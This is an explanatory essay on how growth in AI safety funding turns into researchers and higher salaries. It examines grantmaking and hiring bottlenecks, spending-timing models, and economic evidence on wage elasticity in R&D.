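# Converting Money into AI Safety Research Labor: Wages, Hiring Limits and Absorptive Capacity

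## What stands between a research budget and research effort?

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. AI companies and governments fund part of it, and philanthropic foundations fund much of the work at independent nonprofits. Many of these funders think AI could transform the world within a few years, but nobody knows exactly when, so they have to decide how much to spend now and how much to save. That decision depends on how much research a given sum buys, and how soon. Research is usually measured as research labor, the amount of useful research work being done at a given time, counted in full-time researchers and adjusted for skill. One full-time researcher working for one year supplies one researcher-year.

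Suppose a foundation doubles its AI safety budget. A month later, the research has hardly changed. The foundation has made a few grants and some teams have rented more computing power, but the same people are working on the same problems. After a year, the grantees have filled some new posts, but their experienced staff have spent part of that year reading applications and training newcomers, so output has probably risen by less than headcount. After three years, some of the early hires run their own projects and a few supervise others. The amount of research starts to approach what the foundation intended only around then, and it may still fall well short of double because part of the money went into higher pay. The timing is a guess and will vary a lot between organizations.

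### From the funder's account to a finished piece of research

Before a foundation's money produces a useful result, an organization has to receive a grant, open a job, hire someone and train them. Each step takes time, and some of the money or labor is lost at several of them.

A grant needs a grantmaker, who finds, checks and recommends projects for a funder. This can be quick. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving (2026), formerly Open Philanthropy and probably the largest philanthropic funder in the field, described an initial grant of $10 million to help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. The foundation approved it 12 days after the first conversation. But grantmakers are scarce, which can slow grants down. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*,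 lukeprog (2026), the forum name of a Coefficient Giving staff member, estimated that a new AI grantmaker there would move more than $30 million in the first year. When the foundation hires one fewer, he wrote, that money usually stays in an account for another year.

Then an organization has to plan how to spend the grant. An established group may have a plan ready. A new group needs a founder, a legal entity, an office and a payroll before it can employ anybody, even with a grant as large as the $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. The foundation cites this delay as a reason to fund early, because organizations take time to expand and money is worth more to them now than in two years. Some of the delay has little to do with research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years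 of writing on hiring in the field, found senior operations staff particularly scarce, and an organization without a head of operations may be unable to take on several researchers it could afford.

Part of the grant does not fund new positions. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget more for computing and for salaries that can compete for top talent. Extra computing may well make current researchers more productive, but it does not add anyone to the team. A raise for someone who would have stayed anyway adds no staff and, in the short run, no research.

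Filling openings takes months. *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed the hiring targets for Tsimerman's institute as 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 for September 2027. The institute's grant took 12 days to approve, but the larger team is about a year away even if recruitment goes to plan. Hiring plans often slip. Coefficient Giving itself routinely closes hiring rounds with fewer people than it wanted, according to lukeprog, and in May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. Employers also fill openings with researchers from other safety organizations, which adds nobody to the field as a whole, though no single employer will notice this.

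New hires often cannot yet do research independently. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a program of weeks or months in which newcomers do research under a mentor, and experienced mentors are scarce. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) describes annual or semi-annual cycles with short application windows, so a candidate who misses one may wait half a year or longer, however much money the funder has. Some trainees then take work outside AI safety. MATS, one of the most prestigious fellowships, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives several reasons to suspect a lower share across other programs, especially short or remote ones.

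Even a trained researcher can spend a year on an idea that leads nowhere, or on a question that another group has already answered. Some of this is unavoidable, but it makes headcount, which is what people manage to count, an imperfect measure of the useful work that funders want.

### Stocks and flows

Economists separate stocks from flows. A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the money in a foundation's account, the number of trained researchers or the body of knowledge that they share. A flow is an amount per month or per year: spending, hiring, research done. Flows fill and drain stocks, and for money and staff the bookkeeping is simple:

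money next year = money this year + investment returns + donations − spending

trained staff next year = trained staff this year + newly trained people − departures

Researchers' work builds up knowledge in a similar way, though some of that knowledge goes out of date as AI systems change.

Delaying hiring loses research time even though the money is kept. A foundation that leaves $5 million unspent for a year still has the $5 million, plus whatever it earned. But if ten researchers who could have started in January start in July instead, five researcher-years are lost, and hiring more people later won't recover them. The ten will also have half a year less experience from then on, which matters most if the deadline turns out to be close.

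Published grant totals are hard to interpret because they record commitments rather than the money grantees hold or spend in a year. Coefficient Giving reports recommending more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Spread evenly, that is more than $35 million a year for Redwood and about $23 million a year for Epoch. Both awards count in full toward the total for the year in which the foundation commits the money. Annual commitments can therefore double while grantees' spending rises much more slowly.

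### Splitting growth in spending

What an organization spends in a year equals its headcount multiplied by its cost per head:

S = N × c

Here *S* is spending, *N* is the number of staff and *c* is everything the organization spends divided by that number, so it includes computing, rent and travel as well as pay. For small changes, growth in spending is roughly growth in headcount plus growth in cost per head. The exact version multiplies growth factors:

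(1 + growth in S) = (1 + growth in N) × (1 + growth in c)

If an organization's spending rises by 50% and its cost per head rises by 20%, its headcount grows by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, or 25%. Subtracting 20 from 50 would suggest 30%, which is too high because the organization pays the higher cost for new staff as well as existing staff. Dividing is safer at the growth rates now common in AI safety funding, where subtraction can be badly off.

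The identity is true by definition, so it can't explain anything. Cost per head might have risen because employers bid against each other for the same few people, because the organization chose to hire more senior staff, or because it bought a lot of computing. These causes have quite different consequences for research, but the arithmetic is the same for all three. Distinguishing them requires some terms from economics.

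The elasticity of labor supply is the percentage by which the number of available researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, a 10% raise attracts roughly 20% more qualified people. If the elasticity is near zero, higher pay attracts almost no one, and the extra money mostly goes to existing researchers. In the example above, the elasticity would be a little over 1 if higher pay accounted for the entire cost increase and were the only reason people joined. In practice, people also enter the field because they have become worried about AI, so attributing all of the growth to salaries overestimates the effect of pay.

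An adjustment cost is the output or money that an organization loses by changing its workforce quickly, beyond the new salaries. If everyone on a team of ten spends one day a week interviewing and supervising for six months, the team loses one researcher-year (ten people, a fifth of their time, half a year), which doesn't appear in the accounts. Hiring the same number of people over three years would still take effort, but it would leave more time to learn from bad hires and let the first newcomers help train the next.

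Absorptive capacity has two established meanings. In management research, the term goes back to Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) and means a firm's ability to recognize, take in and use valuable outside knowledge. In philanthropy and foreign aid, it means how much funding a recipient can use well. From here on, it has the funding sense, meaning the amount of extra money or staff per year that an organization or field can take on before the additional value falls below a stated bar.

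Absorptive capacity under that definition depends heavily on where the bar is set. In the comments under lukeprog's post, the blogger Scott Alexander named five organizations that he thought could absorb an extra $10 million with a net positive effect, and asked how a funder could be short of places to put its money. Part of lukeprog's reply was that some grantees could spend more in net-positive ways, but not above the return that Coefficient Giving requires. He also mentioned grantees who want a wider mix of funders, and a queue of renewals that staff had no time to investigate. On the first point, the two could agree about what every organization on the list would achieve with more money and still give different figures for its absorptive capacity, because they were using different bars.

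### Funding and headcount in 2026

Funding has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. In May, lukeprog gave a similar figure of around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funding partner, with more to come from dozens of other donors the foundation advises. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic money for AI safety at probably well over half. If that still holds, the philanthropic total for 2026 is between $1 billion and $2 billion, excluding spending by AI companies and governments.

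Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that some $370 billion more in philanthropic assets could appear, mainly through stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Spending a tenth of that each year would provide close to $40 billion a year for all causes combined. How much would go to AI safety is unknown, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that he had basically no idea how large the foundation's own share would be.

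Headcounts are less reliable. The most detailed, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025), estimates that about 600 full-time staff do technical work and 500 do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 300 and 100. He made what he called an intuitive guess for each organization after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. Curves fitted to his data show technical staff growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%.

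The figure of roughly 1,400 full-time staff comes from Marcus Abramovitch, who commented on lukeprog's post and doubted that the field was so short of grantmakers. He took McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 and assumed exponential growth. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40% a year, and eight more months at that rate gives just under 1,400. McAleese's fitted rates would give a little under 1,300. "cb", a Coefficient Giving grantmaker speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low because McAleese had undercounted staff at the AI companies and missed academics whose work bears on safety. The grantmaker also found the model odd but had no better number to offer.

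Others independently reached the same view. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it was missing dozens of organizations doing at least some safety work. Another noted that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upward, and inferred that he might be undercounting technical staff by 50 to 100%. McAleese's reply weakens that inference. He said he had added organizations, but his new model also gives each organization its present size in every year since its founding, which inflates the early years and doesn't affect the 2025 total.

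A newer count covers only the AI companies. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate in March, which the news digest Mentat, in *Safety's rounding error*, reports as 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese's tables have 105 people at the first three and no entry for xAI. The largest gap is at OpenAI, with about 200 in Olson's count and 25 in his. Replacing his 105 with her 373 would raise the 1,400 to around 1,650, still without the missing academics. But Mentat notes that the column doesn't define "safety", and if Olson's count includes staff who keep a chatbot from giving harmful answers, it covers a wider group than McAleese's. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that nobody has published a reasonably reliable 2026 headcount for the whole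 field. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships during the year, more than any of these estimates of permanent staff.

Dividing Coefficient Giving's commitments by the field's headcount gives a misleading picture of how cost per head is changing. Commitments will grow by a factor of about 2.8 between 2025 and 2026, so if headcount grew by 40%, the identity would imply that cost per head had doubled in a year. Salaries across the field have surely not doubled. Some of the difference is spending on computing, and some is money for later years. The headcount also includes company staff, who aren't paid from grants. Many of the people the new grants will pay for have yet to be hired. Tsimerman's $10 million counts toward the 2026 commitments, but most of his mathematicians, if he finds them, will first appear in a count made in late 2027.

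## How do existing models turn money into research effort?

Models of when to spend money on AI safety skip nearly every step between a grant and a finished piece of research. They replace those steps with a conversion function, which gives the amount of research produced at each rate of spending. Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses the simplest possible function. It assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which Dickens acknowledges in the post is false. He asked only whether funders should spend faster if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is nearer, and found that they should. AGI here means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. With even odds of AGI arriving by about 2050, the best spending rate peaked at 3% of capital a year. With even odds of it arriving within ten years, the rate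 peaked at 5%.

More elaborate models replace his straight line with a curve, or count people separately from money, but they still include surprisingly little about hiring.

### Research as a power of spending

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagined a single funder in charge of all the money meant for reducing risks from AI. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. Money grows with interest and falls with spending:

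dM/dt = r × M − x − y

Here *M* is the funder's capital in millions of dollars, *r* is its yearly growth rate, *x* is yearly spending on research and *y* is yearly spending on influence. The expression dM/dt means the change in *M* per year. Research follows a different equation:

dR/dt = x^η × R^α + λ × R

*R* is the stock of research, measured in quality-adjusted units of effort, so an expert's hour counts for more than a novice's. The exponent η (eta) sets how quickly the returns to spending diminish. At η = 1, twice the money would buy twice the research, and at any lower value each extra dollar buys less than the one before. If the exponent α is positive, new research gets cheaper as the stock grows, and if α is negative, it gets more expensive. λ is the rate at which the stock would grow or shrink with no spending.

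The main results use η = 0.3, α = 0 and λ = −0.03. Because α is zero, R^α always equals 1, so a year's new research is x^0.3. Old research loses value at 3% a year. Doubling spending multiplies new research by 2^0.3, or 1.23, and raising it tenfold multiplies it by 10^0.3, or almost exactly 2. Coefficient Giving's yearly AI safety commitments should grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If research spending rose by the same factor, the formula would give 71% more new research a year.

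With returns diminishing this steeply, spreading money over time produces much more research. At $10 million a year, each year adds 10^0.3 ≈ 2 units of research, so ten years add about 20. Spending the same $100 million in a single year adds 100^0.3 ≈ 4 units, about a fifth as much. These figures ignore interest and decay. If research decays by 3% a year, spreading the money still leaves 4.4 times as much research at the end of the decade as spending it all in the last year, and 5.8 times as much as spending it all in the first.

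The value 0.3 is a guess. All the parameter estimates are Cook's, and he wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more. His 90% interval for η runs from 0.1 to 0.6. A tenfold increase in spending raises new research by a quarter at the low end and quadruples it at the high end. He explained 0.3 by noting that it implies 20% of the spending produces about 60% of the research growth. He suggested estimating η from citations, from votes on the Alignment Forum (a site where safety researchers post their work), or from estimates of researchers' output. Such data could show how much less the hundredth-best researcher produces than the best one, but not how long it takes to find and train the hundredth.

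### Where the researchers are

Cook and Corlouer include skilled safety researchers in *R*, together with technical knowledge and safe AI models that the community controls, so no variable in these equations counts people. To find the starting value of *R*, they estimated that funders had spent $198 million on research since 2005 and ran that spending through the model, rather than counting researchers.

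Putting people and knowledge in one stock has some odd consequences. If the funder stops paying for research altogether, *R* is only 3% lower a year later in the model. That is plausible for knowledge, but most of the researchers would presumably have taken other jobs by then. With α at zero, the researchers already in the stock also don't affect what the next million dollars buys, although in practice they would interview and supervise the new hires.

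The exponent α could capture some of this, and Cook considered it. A larger field may attract better people and offer more separate problems to work on, which would make α positive. But newcomers to a larger field have more to learn, and progress may come to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve, which would make α negative. Cook couldn't tell which effect was larger, so he chose zero, with an interval from −1.5 to 1. When the two researchers tried −0.5 and 0.5, both values led to faster spending than zero. The result for −0.5 surprised them more, and they left it for later work.

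Competition is also missing from the research equation. With the default values filled in, the equation for influence is

dI/dt = y^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25 × I

where *c(t)* falls as more groups try to influence AI developers. In the long run Cook and Corlouer let influence become 50 times as expensive as it was in 2015. The price of research has no such term, so a dollar buys as much research effort after AI companies have started bidding for the same people as it did before.

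### From research to a spending schedule

Research and influence combine into what Cook and Corlouer call preparedness:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The exponent 0.3 here has nothing to do with η. It means that research and influence can only partly replace each other, so a community with a great deal of research and almost no influence is poorly prepared. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve:

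Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

The constants *l* and S₀ set the curve's steepness and midpoint. The funder looks for the schedule that maximizes Q averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI, with success discounted by 2% for each year of delay to allow for other catastrophes.

The two researchers solved this numerically for nine combinations of timeline and difficulty. The best spending rates, averaged over 2022 to 2030, came to roughly these shares of capital per year:

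| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% ("easy") | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% ("medium") | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% ("hard") | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, so they recommended at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. The recommended rate is lowest when the problem is hard and the deadline is distant, because the curve is S-shaped. On its flat left end, a little more preparedness gains almost nothing, so the funder may do better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part.

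The percentages depend on inputs from 2022, so they are not a sound guide to a 2026 budget. The $4 billion of starting capital was a share of the wealth behind the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the post appeared. The calculation also assumed that the capital would grow by 20% a year at first.

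The model's conversion function accounts for diminishing returns at high levels of spending, but not for the difficulty of increasing spending quickly. At the highest rate, 35%, a funder with $4 billion spends $1.4 billion a year. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Philanthropic commitments to AI safety reached the scale of $1.4 billion only in 2026, when grantmakers and experienced staff were in short supply. In the model, the funder could have reached that level immediately.

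### Money after an alarm

Cook and Corlouer's model includes an optional "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns that AGI is a known, short time away. They estimated that the funder would have half a year of warning and could spend a tenth of its capital in that time. They assumed that money can't buy much research so quickly, so they lowered η to 0.05 for research in this period. Doubling the last-minute budget then produces 3.5% more new research, and a tenfold budget produces 12% more.

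The post's reasons for choosing a low exponent are mostly about the people who would do the work. The useful work might be possible only inside a secure laboratory, for a few highly skilled researchers who already have access. Others might panic or duplicate each other's efforts, and money might motivate people less if they thought AGI was close. The post also lists considerations that favor a higher exponent, such as clearer knowledge of what AGI will look like and a greater willingness to work hard, but gives them less weight.

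A low exponent makes research insensitive to money, but it doesn't reliably make research scarce. In millions of dollars, spending at a yearly rate of 800 gives 800^0.3 ≈ 7.4 units of research a year before the alarm and 800^0.05 ≈ 1.4 after it. In billions, the same rate is 0.8, which gives 0.94 units before the alarm and 0.99 after it, so changing the units is enough to make research slightly cheaper after the alarm than before it. A separate multiplier in front of x^η would fix this. The problem doesn't affect the nine schedules in the table, which assume no alarm.

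The model does not connect the two exponents. It applies η = 0.3 to a jump in spending the day before the alarm and η = 0.05 to the same jump a day later. Yet some of the reasons for the low value, especially the small number of people who can do the work, would apply to any sudden increase in spending.

### A stock of people that work uses up

The appendix to *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* has an alternate model that comes nearer to treating labor as something that accumulates. Its main quantity is *K*, a stock of "things that grow", including people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge, with money as one component. The community can leave *K* to grow or draw it down to do work that helps right away, such as putting safety ideas into current AI systems:

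dK/dt = r × K − x

dC/dt = x^η × c(t) − λ × C

*C* is the stock of directly useful work, which goes out of date quickly. Here *x* is the rate at which the community uses up its capacity ("crunching" in the paper). As before, the exponent η is 0.3 and *c(t)* reflects competition. The decay rate λ is 0.5 a year. The paper gives 37% as the share of work still useful after a year, but the correct figure for that rate is 61%.

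Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. The initial rate matches the growth in headcount from 400 to 1,100 between 2022 and 2025, but *K* also includes money and trust, so the match doesn't confirm the rate. More importantly, growth is automatic in the model. The community doesn't choose how many people to hire or train, and mentoring takes no time away from research. Because *K* combines money and people in a single number, the model can't show how one turns into the other.

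The equations also make capacity disappear when the community uses it. Asking a policymaker for a favor may well use up trust, but a researcher who spends a year on a project is still available afterward and has probably learned something. Dickens faced the same problem when a reader asked him to apply his model to labor. He first treated research as using up the worker, then changed the program so that researchers stayed in the labor stock, less 3% a year for those who retire or quit. With a 20% yearly return on building capacity and a median AGI date of 2050, both versions assigned everyone to building capacity for about three decades before moving anyone into research. He wasn't sure he had modeled labor correctly.

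The alternate model also favors waiting. With a median AGI date of 2030, the best schedule uses 5 to 10% of capacity a year for crunching, and for 2040 and 2050 it uses at most about 3%. In every case the heaviest crunching begins after the single most likely date for AGI. One reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* on the Effective Altruism Forum found this very counterintuitive and wondered whether it was a reductio of the model. The result follows from the assumptions, because waiting another year is better as long as capacity grows faster than the yearly chance of AGI falls. The weak point is probably the growth rate, because a shortage of mentors or recruits never slows it in the model. This rapid growth also makes mistakes about timing more harmful. Cook found in the follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines*, that better knowledge of the AGI date was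 worth more in this model than in the main one, and he thought this was partly because early spending gives up higher returns.

If an alarm goes off, the community can turn part of *K* into useful work one for one, with no diminishing returns. In the main model, a larger reserve of money would have added almost nothing at that point. This difference makes some sense, since people already in the field can drop their current projects within days, while funders still have to find someone to hire.

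### People as a separate input

*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) treats people and money as separate resources. It models the effective altruism movement as a whole over the very long run, with no AI deadline. The project began in 2020, and some of its conclusions changed before the joint version came out.

In the 2020 version, the movement needs both money and labor for direct work, meaning whatever it does to improve the world:

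E = A^s × L^(1−s)

*A* is the money spent on direct work, *L* is the number of members doing it, and *s* is a number between 0 and 1. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. With *s* at 0.5, as in the worked examples, doubling both inputs doubles the effort, while doubling the money alone multiplies it by 1.41. So some of the diminishing returns ease when the movement finds more people, whereas under x^0.3 they are permanent.

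The number of members, *P*, grows only through recruitment, which itself takes money and people:

dP/dt = −0.05 × P + b × (B^s × N^(1−s))^0.44

Here 5% of members leave each year, *B* is the recruitment budget, *N* is the number of recruiters, and *b* reflects how easy recruiting is. A movement that only replaces the people who leave recruits 5% of its membership each year. If it doubles *B* without adding recruiters, it recruits 16% more people, or 5.8% of its membership, and its labor grows by less than 1% in the first year.

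Members who do neither direct work nor recruitment earn money in ordinary jobs and donate *w* dollars a year. Moving one of them into direct work therefore costs the movement *w*, and the move is worthwhile only if the person adds at least as much as *w* dollars spent on direct work would. The same holds for recruitment. At the optimum the comparison must come out even in both places, which gives a balance condition:

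[(1 − s₁) / s₁] × A / L = [(1 − s₂) / s₂] × B / N

The exponents s₁ and s₂ are the values of *s* for direct work and recruitment. If they are equal, the movement should spend the same amount per direct worker as per recruiter. If it is spending twice as much per recruiter, it would do better to move some money to direct work or some people to recruitment.

Both sides of the condition also equal *w*. The example sets *w* at $2,000 a year, which is 5% of a $40,000 salary, so with *s* at 0.5 the best plan spends $2,000 a year for each person in direct work. No research institute could run on that amount, which makes sense only because *w* is what a member would otherwise have donated. The equations contain no salary for direct workers, so they can't show what it costs to hire a researcher away from another job.

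In the 2020 version, the share of direct workers among people who do either direct work or recruitment falls toward zero in the long run in almost all cases. The number of direct workers keeps growing, but the number of recruiters grows faster. The shift is extremely slow. In the two worked examples, the share of members in direct work eventually falls by 0.8% and 0.02% a year, so it takes more than 80 years to halve in one and about 3,500 in the other. In a simulation of the slower example, direct workers still outnumbered recruiters after 10,000 years. The result therefore makes no practical difference to anyone planning around AGI.

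In their joint model, Sempere and Trammell found that, for a sufficiently patient movement, total membership levels off and the shares of members in direct work and recruitment become constant. Almost all the money, however, ends up going to just one of these activities, which can be either one. Sempere explained in the comments that the ceiling on membership depends on how quickly the returns to recruitment diminish. If each additional recruiter brings in fewer people, extra money can't make up for it, and members leave in proportion to their number, departures eventually catch up with recruitment. If every recruiter can continue to bring in a person a year, or if more money always brings in more people, the movement can keep growing.

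One of the two joint models adds the missing route from capital to labor by letting the movement hire outsiders. In that model, a patient movement hires outsiders in the long run, while its own members stop earning money to donate. But both joint models treat all members as alike, so a newcomer can do the same work as a veteran and recruit others for it.

### One exponent and no memory

The obstacles that slow down a doubled research budget don't last equally long. Higher salaries are permanent, while the burden of interviewing and training eases after the first year or so. A shortage of mentors shrinks as new researchers gain experience, and when good projects run out, grantmakers can help start others. In Cook and Corlouer's main model the exponent 0.3 stands for all of this at once. (Read as a statement about pay alone, it would mean that 1% higher salaries attract only about 0.4% more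 researchers.)

The formula also takes no account of earlier spending. Suppose a funder spends $10 million, $20 million, $40 million and $80 million on research in four successive years. With α at zero and ignoring decay, x^0.3 gives 2.0 + 2.5 + 3.0 + 3.7 ≈ 11.2 units. Any other order gives the same total, even if the funder starts with $80 million before any organization has an office, or if spending alternately rises and falls. With spending that rises and falls, real organizations would have to hire people, lay them off and hire again.

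Cook and Corlouer saw part of the difficulty. They wrote that too little vetting capacity and too few large, high-return projects seemed to be holding funders back, and that grantmakers could help by seeding new projects. They mentioned letting η change over time, or letting returns depend on the funder's spending in the previous year. They left out the dependence on past spending because it would make the model more complicated, harder to use and perhaps impossible to solve.

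The two extensions imply different timing. A funder has reason to wait if returns improve over time regardless of what it spends, but reason to start early if they improve because of its spending the year before. To illustrate the second effect, suppose new research is x^0.1 × z^0.2, where *z* is last year's spending. With this formula, permanently doubling the budget buys 7% more research in the first year and 23% more from the second year on, so the long-run response is the same as before. If spending was $10 million in the year before the schedule starts, the rising schedule gives 10.0 units and the same amounts in falling order give 11.0, because the second year uses the capacity built in the first. However, the rising schedule leaves more capacity for a fifth year, and the exponents are made up. A proper treatment would track headcount and limit how fast it can grow.

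So when funding increases suddenly, a fixed exponent can overestimate what the money buys in the next few months and leave out the larger team that the funder may have two years later. Which error matters more depends on the deadline. A funder who expects AGI within the year should be more skeptical of new hires than the formula implies, while one with four or five years has more reason to begin hiring now.

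There is still a good case for leaving memory of past spending out of the model. The model already has about 40 free parameters, few of which anyone has measured, and the solver doesn't always find the best schedule. A hiring delay would add at least one more parameter, and in 2022 there was hardly any data to set it with. Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random and found that the best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year, again above what funders were spending. This makes the direction of the advice more credible, but all the random versions share the same equation, so they can't show what difference memory would make. One exponent is probably good enough for comparing two steady budgets over a decade. But Coefficient Giving expects to commit nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and the formula predicts as much research from such an increase as if the money had been flowing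 for years.

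## Does a larger budget buy more researchers or higher salaries?

A larger budget usually buys some of both. The split depends on how many more people are willing to do the work when pay rises, which economists write as a supply curve:

L = A × w^ε

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *w* is yearly pay and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of labor supply. *A* stands for everything else that brings people into the field, such as worry about AI. Suppose for now that the whole budget goes on pay, so S = w × L. Putting the supply curve into the budget gives S = A × w^(1+ε), and solving for pay and then for labor gives

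w = (S / A)^(1/(1+ε))

L = A^(1/(1+ε)) × S^(ε/(1+ε))

The two exponents on *S* add up to 1, because whatever growth in the budget doesn't buy people must go into pay. A doubled budget then has these effects:

| Elasticity | Researchers | Pay | Share of the new money spent on raises for existing staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.26 | × 1.59 | 59% |
| 1 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 | 41% |
| 3 | × 1.68 | × 1.19 | 19% |
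| 10 | × 1.88 | × 1.07 | 7% |

One more researcher costs more than one salary if the employer has to raise everyone's pay to attract the newcomer. Differentiating the budget with respect to headcount gives the full cost:

dS/dL = w × (1 + 1/ε)

If an organization has 20 researchers at $300,000 each and the elasticity is 1, hiring a twenty-first, which is 5% more staff, requires raising pay by 5%, or $15,000 per researcher. The new researcher costs $315,000 and the raises for the other 20 cost $300,000, for a total of $615,000. The formula gives a slightly different figure, $600,000, because it is exact only for very small changes. With an elasticity of 0.5 it gives $900,000, and with an elasticity of 3 it gives $400,000.

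An employer could try to pay only newcomers more. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the budget would then buy 62% more researchers instead of 41%. But the saving probably wouldn't last, because colleagues compare salaries and anyone who feels underpaid can apply for the same job at another employer.

If ε/(1+ε) equals Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, the elasticity is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, and doubling the budget would raise pay by 62%. This is only arithmetic, and Cook's interval for the exponent corresponds to elasticities from 0.11 to 1.5. If 0.3 is about right, the elasticity of researcher supply with respect to pay must be higher than 0.43, because the exponent also covers obstacles other than pay.

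### Scientists' pay when governments spend more

The best-known evidence that research money can go to higher salaries comes from the United States. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, noted that most spending on research and development (R&D) is pay. If the number of scientists barely responds to salaries, extra government research spending mostly raises those salaries. He tested this using wages from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey.

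Federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, most of all in occupations close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), which gives the period as 1968 to 1994, also lists mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers among those who gained. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, saw no such raises. This contrast is the most persuasive part of the result, because a general boom would presumably have raised civil engineers' pay too. It isn't conclusive, since a military build-up also creates engineering jobs outside research.

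Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50% too high, because they count higher pay as extra research. He added that government funding directly crowds out private research. A computer company with no federal contract still has to match the salaries that federal money has pushed up, so it can afford fewer engineers. According to the Forbes article, most of the money went into higher salaries, but Goolsbee wrote only "a significant fraction" in his abstract.

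Goolsbee's range can be roughly compared with the table above. An estimate that is 30 to 50% too high shows 130 to 150 units of extra research where there are really 100. In the simple model, spending grows 1 + 1/ε times as fast as labor (for small changes), so the range corresponds to an elasticity of 2 to 3.3. If only half of research spending is pay, the elasticity falls to between 1 and 1.7. Goolsbee calls supply "quite inelastic", a phrase economists usually reserve for values below 1, so these converted elasticities are weak evidence. But an elasticity of 0.43 would mean spending grows more than three times as fast as the workforce, which is more extreme than any of his headline figures.

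Later studies also found that research subsidies raise pay, though mostly by less. In *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, Wolff and Reinthaler (2008) compared how much businesses spent on research with how many people they employed in it, across a panel of rich countries. Subsidies raised spending by about 20% more than employment. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 20 to 30%, and found that raising the subsidy rate by one percentage point led to at least 1% more research jobs in the long run. On these figures, most of the money paid for additional people.

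Higher pay may not explain the whole gap. Thomson and Jensen (2010), in *The Effects of Public Subsidies on R&D Employment*, pointed out that firms might have bought more equipment per researcher. They also objected that Wolff and Reinthaler had left out tax incentives, which governments often use in place of grants. Instead of measuring spending, they counted full-time researchers in the business sectors of OECD countries between 1980 and 2005. Both grants and tax incentives raised the count, which they regarded as strong support for the policies.

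In *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, Lokshin and Mohnen (2013) used firm-level data from 1997 to 2004, when the Dutch government paid part of the wages of research staff through the tax system. They estimated that pay rose by 0.2% for every 1% increase in the fraction of the wage that the scheme covered, and by 0.24% in the long run. If the government raises that fraction from 20% to 22%, an increase of a tenth, pay rises by 2%, which uses up practically all of the extra subsidy. If the fraction goes from 40% to 44%, the same 2% raise uses up about half. A small elasticity can therefore still mean that staff receive much of the extra money. An earlier paper, *Wage effects of R&D tax incentives* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2008), found that the effect on wages was smaller than the effect on real research investment.

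Pay can also rise for reasons other than scarcity. When a firm receives a subsidy, for example, its staff may bargain for a share. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026), a review of about two decades of studies, describes work by Howell and Brown on small American firms that won Department of Energy grants. The firms hired more people, and earnings also grew faster, but the earnings growth came from existing employees, especially those with long tenure. Howell and Brown attribute this to the firms having been short of cash and having underpaid their staff. Some safety nonprofits may owe a similar debt to early employees who worked for little. Paying it adds no researchers, though it may keep a few from leaving.

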